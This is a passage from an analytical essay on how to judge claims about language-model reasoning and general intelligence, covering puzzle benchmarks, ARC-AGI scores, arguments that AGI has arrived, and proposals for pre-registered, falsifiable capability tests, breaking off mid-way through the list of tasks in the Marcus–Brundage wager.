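If small errors cause the failures, catching them one at a time should also restore success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. Each request to a language model covers a single move. The system discards answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. Suppose each answer is right 99 percent of the time, the errors are independent, and the winner needs a lead of four. A wrong answer then wins about once in 96 million moves. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 1 percent.

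The system completed more than a million steps without an error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models. This is strong evidence that unchecked errors were a large part of the problem. The result does not show that any of those models could solve the puzzle alone, because the surrounding software divided up the work and counted the votes. Unchecked errors may also explain why asking Gemini for a few moves at a time did not help, since nothing in that experiment corrected mistakes.

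### How newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty, without letting them use tools. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the original study, generally failed at lower levels of difficulty than those two.

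The newer models still failed at some point on most of the puzzles. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable, while the others often failed from the second level onward. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding to a higher level than the others.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because real reasoning should get worse gradually. But they also point out that a constant chance of error at each step produces a sharp collapse in a long puzzle. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point. They count an incomplete or unreadable answer as a "collapse", which mixes reasoning failures with the output problems Lawsen complained about.

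None of this changes what Shojaee's team measured in the earlier models. The newer results can test the claim of a lasting barrier only if someone specifies what the barrier prevents. If the claim is that reasoning models cannot get three pairs across the river, Gemini 2.5 Pro refuted it within months. If it is that no system built from language models can carry out thousands of steps without error, Meyerson and colleagues refuted it in November 2025. All these results are compatible with a weaker claim, that every model working alone will fail if the puzzle is long enough. But that is presumably true of people as well, so it gives no reason to call a model's thinking an illusion. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the leading models, so the levels at which they failed do not show where the best models of late 2026 would fail.

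### A different kind of test: GSM-Symbolic

*The Illusion of Thinking* shares four of its six authors with a related 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models usually scored lower on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

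Changing a name in a problem challenges a claimed ability more directly than making a puzzle longer does. Anyone may do worse on a longer puzzle, but a new name should make no difference to a person or system that can do the sum.

Drops of a few points between sets may be chance, since a model with a true success rate of 80 percent will typically score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100 problems. A fall across many models is better evidence, but their results are not independent because they all answered the same original problems. If the altered problems use larger numbers, harder arithmetic could also cause part of the drop. None of these points explains the largest drops from irrelevant clauses.

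The best of the later models perform much more consistently when testers reword a question, as GPT-6.2 Astra's high minimum score in Humanity's First Exam showed. That test did not use the GSM-Symbolic problems, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Verdicts on the excuses

| Excuse for the puzzle failures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The answer was too long for the token limit | Accept for 13 or more disks; reject for 8 |
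| The models stopped early by choice | Accept for answers that say so; it does not explain wrong moves, and shorter requests did not rescue Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| The river crossing was impossible | Accept for six or more pairs in a boat for three; irrelevant to the failures with three pairs |
| Blocks World asked for the shortest solution | Reasonable but untested |
| The models could write a program | Accept as evidence that they had the method; reject as evidence that they could carry it out unaided |
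| Random word choice caused the errors | Reject for DeepSeek-R1, the model tested |
| Small errors accumulated | Accept as the best explanation so far for the Tower of Hanoi, though it concedes that the models could not reliably follow a long procedure; it does not explain the early mistakes in River Crossing |

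## Claims about general intelligence and the charge of moving the goalposts

The dispute over the Apple puzzles was partly about what "reasoning" includes. "Intelligence" is even vaguer, and people who argue about whether AI has it often accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts. The charge is that critics name a task that only an intelligent system could do, then name a harder one once a system does it.

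Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives several examples of people changing what they count as intelligence after a machine succeeds. Many people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which chess seemed less important. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time, according to Johnson, and the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as a mechanical trick once a machine acquires it, because they want humanity to remain distinct.

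The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can have financial consequences. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announces that it has reached AGI, and since October 2025 their contract has required an expert panel to verify any such announcement.

Each of the old standards relied on the auxiliary assumption that only a generally intelligent system could meet it. When a machine meets such a standard, either the machine is generally intelligent or the assumption was false. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which was separate evidence against the assumption. Critics were right to give up chess as a test of general intelligence, provided they admitted that a machine could now play it.

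### Finding out what the question was

People sometimes change the standard because they are still working out what they meant. Suppose a head teacher asks whether a model can mark essays, and the vendor shows that its marks match her teachers' marks on average. She then asks whether they also match for pupils who spell badly, and the vendor complains that she has changed the question. She did change it, because her first question was a poor way to find out whether she should use the model. She could have avoided the argument by telling the vendor at the start what she had to decide.

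This defence would not help her if no result could ever satisfy her. She should be able to say which result would, and she should hold her human markers to the same condition.

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when a change of standard is justified, describes a student in a seminar on friendship with chatbots who had close friends they knew only through text. Comparing these friends with chatbots made the student notice an unspoken expectation that if one friend travelled near another, they would meet. The student had never thought of this as part of friendship, but had not invented it to exclude chatbots, since even before the comparison a friend would have been hurt to learn that the other had visited without telling them.

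The essay uses Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes to separate such discoveries from evasions. A new standard is legitimate if the critic offers a positive account of the ability, a way to measure it and new predictions, but not if its only purpose is to protect the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent. The essay's main example of a legitimate new standard is the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks.

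### What the ARC-AGI benchmarks measure

In 2019 the researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize now runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Its *ARC-AGI Series* explains that skill alone is a bad measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data. The benchmarks' puzzles therefore require only basic knowledge that people acquire very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist.

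| Version | Task | Released | Early scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 2019 | GPT-3, 0%; GPT-4o, 5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | March 2025 | GPT-4.5, 0%; o3, 1–2% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | 100% |

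The final column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. In the third, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid and a few controls, but no explanation of the rules or how to win.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)². An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Testers stop an agent after it takes five times as many actions as the person needed, so an agent that finished every level just before that point would score 4 percent. The leading models scored 0.5 percent or less at the launch, so they left most of the games unfinished rather than finishing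 them slowly.

*Summits and Goalposts* cites scores from spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent in September, a little over five months after the benchmark's launch. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version after about five years, and models approached human scores on the second after about a year.

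### Whether ARC-AGI moved the goalposts

The timing mostly supports Chollet. The Decoder reported that he was preparing the third version while the best models were scoring 1 or 2 percent on the second, so he cannot have invented it to avoid admitting defeat. The second version came out three months after o3 succeeded on the first, but Chollet had responded to that success by saying that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison 2024).

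The scores also suggest that the third version measures something new. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the second version and 7.8 percent on the third. As late as November, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 and 2.6 percent.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for some of the earlier progress. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, so little about the real test is new to the model. The paper gives independent evidence that this is more than a convenient excuse. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours in its reasoning, although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC-AGI or its colour code. Unfamiliar tasks were also much harder at first, as the explanation implied they would be.

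ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after learning to win. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it admits that this was wrong. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize agrees that Astra cleared the bar it had set, but does not call Astra an AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

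ARC Prize also changed a rule that had kept scores down. At first it tested models through a minimal harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Chollet agreed to allow general-purpose settings that were available to every customer, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent when it keeps its reasoning between moves and 70.3 percent when it keeps only the notes it writes. Human players remember what they were thinking, so the higher score seems fairer to compare with theirs.

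The human standard is also more lenient than it sounds. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of about ten people finished each game, so many individuals would not finish them all. But people are still much more efficient if efficiency includes money. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

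*Summits and Goalposts* compares each new version of ARC-AGI to the prediction of Neptune, which gives the benchmark too much credit. Le Verrier predicted where the planet would be and could have been wrong, whereas ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so early failures on those tasks are partly a result of how they were chosen. *ARC-AGI-3* itself calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

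The riskier claim is that such tasks still exist. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wrote when it previewed the third version of its benchmark, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". The claim that such tasks exist can fail if people search seriously and find none. But it's easy to defend, because a single odd weakness is enough to support it, and a system with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths, like the ones Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, might always have one.

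### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in *Nature* that the search for remaining gaps is misguided, because current language models are already generally intelligent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with strong performance within them.
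3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
4. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current models converse well, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of most people.
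6. Current models therefore have general intelligence.

The third premise does much of the work, because it disposes of most of the usual objections. The table gives some of them, with Chen and colleagues' answers and replies from philosophers and other readers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

| Objection | Answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | An alien who spoke to us only by radio could be intelligent, and paralysis did not reduce Stephen Hawking's intelligence | Daniel Story: the article begins by defining AGI as doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve movement |
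| Models do not set their own goals | An oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent | Will Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and the oracle is no argument against this |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases | Elisa Freschi: models' mistakes have a different cause and can be completely unlike ours |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that children recognise patterns and models do not |

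The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against the fourth premise. In principle, an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible message could pass any written test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He also denies that treating people and machines differently is a bias, because we know that other people have brains like ours, and this is relevant evidence when we explain their behaviour. In the same way, a quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, unless we know that someone has been making convincing imitations.

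The table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues can accept that, since they treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates. Maudlin's point about background knowledge is harder to answer, because the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. But a real model cannot contain a reply to every possible message, so something else must explain how it answers new questions. Until a critic says what that is, the background knowledge is a reason to be cautious, but we cannot use it to predict what the models will fail at.

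*Turing cycles* rejects the question of whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This description seems right, but it would not help the panel that has to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

### Which side narrowed its terms

Story is right that Chen and colleagues change their terms. They begin with almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then exclude those that need a body. The exclusion has some independent support, because we treat paralysed people, such as Stephen Hawking, as intelligent. But Hawking understood space and objects, so his case supports excluding physical movement but not that understanding.

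Most of their other answers follow one rule, that a shortcoming does not disqualify a machine if a person could have it and still be generally intelligent. A general rule is better than a new excuse for every failure, but this one is too lenient when applied to one shortcoming at a time. One generally intelligent person may have false memories, another may be unable to move, and a third may learn very slowly. That does not show that a system with all three problems would be generally intelligent.

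Optimists can also move the goalposts, by adopting a definition that is easier to meet. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chen and colleagues require neither autonomy nor economic value. If they are right, AGI has arrived by their definition, but a company that cited them to show it had met the charter's definition would be using evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

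Conner suggests that general intelligence requires transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. If so, he thinks, language models may be incapable of general intelligence even in principle. A month after he wrote this, ARC-AGI-3 presented models with games whose objectives they had to discover, and by September Astra was winning nearly all of them. Conner could fairly reply that the standard prompt gave the model the goal of winning, so it only had to find out what winning meant. He would then need to say what a system must do to count as forming a goal of its own.

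### "The next model will fix it"

Optimists and sceptics have both made predictions based on their broader views. When a model fails at a task, people who expect continued scaling and training to produce general ability often say that the next model will succeed.

This reply has often been right, but it is of little use for prediction unless someone specifies the task and the date. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in June 2022, when image generators were bad at combining details. He bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 a model would manage at least three of five awkward scenes, including an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. A scene would count if at least one picture in ten got every detail right. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. But he had asked for robots instead of people, because Imagen did not generate people, and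 he withdrew the announcement after readers objected. He won in 2025 with GPT-4o.

Vitor had doubted that such systems could learn to combine details this way without a deeper change, so the result counts against a specific prediction. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was reliable, because the test required only one success in ten.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* made a similar prediction in 2026. Critics had pointed out that models could draw a possum but mislabeled its body parts. The commenter expected models to pass this test within one to three years, because developers had attached the vision components to finished language models and could train the two together. This prediction is better than a bare promise about the next model because it gives a cause and a date, both of which anyone can check.

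The ARC-AGI scores are mixed evidence for the optimists. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, the best-known language models gained about five points on the first version. At that pace they would have needed another 66 years to reach the score that o3 achieved later in 2024. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier scores would have been badly wrong, and so would anyone who expected larger models trained only to predict text to succeed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still do poorly on the first version. The improvement came from training models to reason and giving them much more computing time for each puzzle. Optimists can take credit for this if they predicted it, but not if they expand the meaning of "scaling" afterwards to include each method that succeeds.

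Model size also explains less than a simple scaling view implies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3 while running offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours. It used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that another offline system with the same underlying model and time limit scored 16.5 percent. Most of that difference must come from the surrounding software and extra training. Both teams designed their systems for ARC-AGI, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

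### The view that models only recombine patterns

The opposing commitment is that language models recombine patterns from their training data and cannot go beyond them. The best-known attempt to derive predictions from something like this view is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues. They reasoned that systems trained to predict the next word should do better when the task, the input or the right answer is common in ordinary text, even if this doesn't affect the logic of the task. For example, someone who decodes a simple cipher letter by letter should do equally well whether the hidden message is a normal sentence or an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the message was probable and 13 percent when it was improbable, as predicted, so the work was progressive by Lakatos's standard.

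In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer tokens, when the answer was probable. The prediction that probability affects performance was therefore right, but anyone who had concluded from GPT-4's failures that language models could not do the rare tasks was wrong. Models have changed a lot since o1, so neither this test nor the one on GPT-4 shows how large the effect is now.

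Many sceptics make the broader claim that models can only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between examples they have seen. Another commenter on Leiter Reports points out that interpolation is hard to define for a system with so many inputs and so much training data. By one mathematical definition, almost every new input lies outside the range of the system's examples, so models extrapolate all the time. A defender of the claim concedes in the same discussion that most human science is also interpolation if the term is defined loosely. Sceptics need a definition under which some possible result would contradict the claim.

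### Solutions to open problems

Mathematicians now have several counterexamples to the claim that language models cannot produce correct results that were not in their training data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. In November, Gil Kalai wrote about the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the idea that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape in any number of dimensions.

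The usual reasons for dismissing a success are weak here. The models could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found. A lucky guess is also implausible, because a proof has to be right at every step and others can check it. For the Hirsch conjecture, a computer program called Lean checked the proof.

Because failed attempts rarely make the news, the proofs show only that models can sometimes solve open problems, not that they do so reliably. Alpöge's proof is direct evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, and weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

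A sceptic can still say that the proofs recombine known techniques. This may be true of some of them, and mathematicians can check by examining each proof. But many human proofs also recombine known techniques, and we don't usually say that the mathematicians who wrote them only recombine patterns. If the sceptic counts every possible proof as recombination, the claim gives no reason to expect a model to fail at the next problem.

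ARC Prize says on its website that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The new proofs may not refute this claim, because somebody else had already stated the problems and solving them may not count as "open-ended" discovery. According to Faisal, the organisers say the 2026 results show that AI can work through open problems once people have formalised them. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. By the standard of *Summits and Goalposts*, this will be a legitimate new goal if they say in advance what counts as a new idea, and if they would judge a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way whether it came from a person or a machine.

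### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed a more definite limit in November 2026. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. *ARC-AGI-3* had described a similar limit in the spring. It said that reasoning models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

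This limit has a plausible mechanism. Developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the right answers, but only if something can easily identify them. The limit also fits the record. Computers can check a proof in Lean and tell when a player has won a game, so the limit would predict both the mathematical results and the ARC-AGI-3 scores. *ARC-AGI-3*'s other condition, knowledge of the domain, fits the record less well, because Astra learned games that were supposed to be unfamiliar. Someone could defend that condition by supposing that OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, but would need evidence like the colour code that revealed Gemini 3's training.

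The danger is that people will see the results before deciding which tasks count as open-ended. To show that a model has improved at an open-ended task, someone has to score its work, and a defender of the limit can then say the task was verifiable all along.

Defenders of the limit can avoid this by classifying the tasks first. People who have not seen any model's results could rate how quickly and accurately experts can check an answer to each task. Proving a given lemma would be near one end of the scale, and choosing which of ten research projects to fund near the other. Experts could then judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. For the research projects, they could wait a few years to see which succeeded. If the limit is real, models should improve more slowly, relative to people, on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If they improve just as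 fast at choosing projects as at proving lemmas, the claim is wrong.

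## Norms that would make capability claims testable

Anyone who defends the limit on open-ended tasks has to classify the tasks before seeing any results. Anyone who makes a capability claim should also say in advance what would count against it. In the egg example, people began arguing about prompts and wording only after the model had failed, when each side already knew which answer it wanted.

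### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "does graduate-level chemistry". A sceptic replies that the model cannot work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra, the measurements chemists use to identify compounds. No test result would clearly contradict either statement. The table rewrites both so that a test could show them to be false. Its details are invented, but a real claim would need an entry in every row.

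| What to specify | "It does graduate-level chemistry" | "It cannot work out structures from spectra" |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model M, version of 1 December 2026, highest reasoning setting | The same |
| Tools and help | It may run programs but not search the web; the developer publishes the prompt | Any prompt and any chemistry software, but no web search |
| Attempts | One per question | Any amount of working, but one final answer per compound |
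| Task population | Questions from first-year graduate chemistry exams that 60 named universities set in 2027 | Compounds that ten named laboratories make in 2027 and have not published |
| Sampling | An outsider draws 200 questions at random | An outsider draws 30 compounds at random |
| Success threshold | 80% right | Better than guessing |
| Comparison group | 40 second-year doctoral students with the same questions and tools | Experienced chemists, who must have solved each compound from the same spectra |
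| Scope conditions | Written questions in English; no laboratory work | Spectra supplied as lists of numbers |
| The speaker withdraws the claim if | The model gets 150 or fewer right, or the students average over 5 points more | The model gets three or more right |

The cut-off in the chemistry test makes it a severe test, meaning that a claim that was false by a wide margin would very probably fail it. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would get at least 151 of the 200 questions right about 95 percent of the time, while a model with a rate of 70 percent would do so only about 5 percent of the time. A test with 50 questions and a cut-off of 38 would be much weaker, because the 80 percent model would fail it 19 percent of the time and the 70 percent model would pass it 22 percent of the time. Even the 200-question test can't reliably detect a small exaggeration, because a model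 with a rate of 75 percent would pass it nearly half the time.

The students are included because the claim contains the word "graduate-level." If they averaged 95 percent on these questions, a model that scored 80 would be well below their level.

The sceptic also has to say how much elicitation would count as a fair try. One reasonable standard would give three people who expect the model to succeed a week and $5,000 of computing each to find the best method, using practice compounds. They would then commit to the method before seeing the 30 test compounds.

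The limit of one final answer per compound reduces the effect of luck. Suppose each set of spectra leaves at least 100 plausible structures, so a guess has at most a 1% chance of being right. If the testers let the model guess 20 times per compound and kept the best guess, it could get five or six of the 30 right by luck. With one answer per compound, it would get three or more right by luck only about once in 300 tests.

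If the model gets two or fewer right, the sceptic can say that, with this much help, it probably solves less than a fifth of such compounds, but not that it can't do the task at all. A model that solves a fifth of them would get at least three right 96 percent of the time, but one that solves a tenth would do so only 59 percent of the time.

A blogger can fill in the table as well as a company can, at almost no cost, but running the test is expensive. If each chemistry question takes an expert two hours to prepare, check and mark, 200 questions take 400 hours, and the students need paying too. The developer is the obvious one to pay for the test because it advertises the model, but it should not choose the questions.

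### Registering predictions

A developer could fill in every row and still mislead people by running the test several times and publishing only the best result. With fresh questions each time, the 70 percent model would have a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five runs. Registration prevents this if the developer posts the plan publicly, with a date, and commits to publishing every run.

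People can learn from forecasts of AI progress that include numbers. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's own figures from March 2025 were also too low, and readers could check this only because Todd had published them.

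Vague predictions are hard to score even when they have dates. *2025 in AI predictions* judged Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 "mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. Another forecast gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That forecast was easy to evaluate, and none of the models solved one.

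A prediction should also state a success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on programming tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and required few new ideas. At a 90 percent success rate, it forecast tasks of only hours or days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar gap on 19 programming tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

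Registration does not improve a bad test, and it makes mistakes in the plan harder to correct. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing dated amendments before they see any results. Registration should not discourage exploration, since a tester can report an accidental discovery as an accident and then register a proper test.

### Saying how far a result extends

Psychologists have a similar problem, because their findings may not apply beyond the people they tested. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, complained that few papers identify the population their conclusions are about, so readers assume the broadest one. They proposed that every empirical paper state which people, materials, procedures and historical conditions its result should extend to, and why.

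One example is a study of bridge players who overestimated how well they would do in each session but accurately remembered how well they had done. The proposed statement says that the finding should extend to other games in which the same people compete regularly, but perhaps only to games that involve luck as well as skill. If chess players turn out to remember their results differently, the statement will already have included that limit.

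Simons and colleagues recommend ending the list of conditions a result depends on with a standard sentence saying that the authors have no reason to believe it depends on anything else. This would be useful in AI because it makes it harder to add exclusions after a failure. A developer who has included the sentence and later blames a failure on decimals cannot claim to have excluded decimals all along. The developer has to present the problem as a new finding about the model and give evidence for it.

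*Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that people often can't settle afterwards whether a second study repeated the first, because they can interpret differences in procedure in more than one way. The case for these statements rests on examples and on authors' and editors' incentives, without a comparison showing that papers with them hold up better. But a statement takes only a paragraph, and journals and conferences could require one. The main danger is that cautious authors will narrow their claims until nothing interesting is left, so editors would have to judge whether the remaining claim is worth publishing.

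Fodor finds that few makers of AI benchmarks explain why they chose their tasks or show that high scores predict success at useful work. He cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* says that almost all studies report only accuracy on one benchmark, without checking whether the model gives the same answer twice, copes with reworded questions or does well on other tests of the same ability. Neither source counts how many benchmarks have these problems.

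### Controls and unpublished questions

One easy way to check whether a test is severe is to give it to a system that plainly lacks the ability. Fodor describes a program that gave the same output to every instruction, in a format designed to confuse automated graders. It fooled graders as advanced as GPT-4 about 80 percent of the time. Graders have improved since then, but anyone who uses a model to mark answers can still run this check. If a program like this gets a high mark, then a high mark on that test is weak evidence of ability.

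Controls can also show that a success is real but supports a narrower claim. Language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. Researchers then trained models on neuroscience articles with the characters in reverse order, and those models did slightly better. The models can evidently predict the results, but their success doesn't show that they understand an abstract the way an expert does.

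Testers can learn more by asking for an explanation as well as an answer. In one study, three reasoning models and a group of people attempted puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC puzzles, and stated the rule they had used. When the models' answers were right, they gave a correct rule of the kind the puzzle's maker intended about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model has grasped the intended idea than that a person has, though people also sometimes get the answer without it.

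Keeping test questions unpublished reduces contamination. In one science benchmark that Fodor cites, GPT-4 got 65 percent of the public physics questions right but only 26 percent of the freshly generated ones. Changing only the numbers in a question may not be enough, because a model can also learn the question's form. But outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they can't see, and unpublished questions still reach the developer if testers send them to a model on its servers. A test's owner could let independent experts audit the key, and publish each set of questions after retiring it.

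Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries from September to November 2026, used unreleased data to test how well people understand AI models. Teams submitted programs that predicted whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly. The organisers scored the predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. The same method could test a developer's scope conditions, because a developer that knows where its model works should be able to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

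### Reporting all the attempts

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems, for less than $2,000 each, whose main results mathematicians had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Solving ten of 12 problems would suggest a very different model from solving ten of 5,000.

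The company did better in October. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it arranged the 722 papers into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate is about 9 percent if each group solves one problem, or about 18 percent if every paper solves a different one. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so those successes did not depend on someone steering the model.

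The total of 4,000 gives a rough idea of how often the model can solve open problems, at least ones like those OpenAI chose. Reporting the total takes little work, since a company already has records of what it ran. The main drawback is embarrassment, which may be why companies tend to leave the total out.

### Tests that opponents design together

Rivals who run separate experiments can argue for a long time. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer kind behaviour. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helper scenes. When they made the climber bounce in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The original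 study's first author replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The dispute improved the evidence, but it took 17 years. If the two sides had agreed on the puppet show beforehand, they could have dealt with the bouncing and the climber's goal in a single experiment. AI researchers have even more reason to design tests jointly, because a model may be out of date before a second experiment. Joint design takes longer at the start, and it requires opponents willing to say which result would change their minds. A funder or an independent institute could pay for the test and choose someone to settle disagreements.

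### The Marcus and Brundage wager

A public bet is a cheaper kind of joint test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out the terms of one on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
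2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive
3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without made-up facts
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert
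7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays
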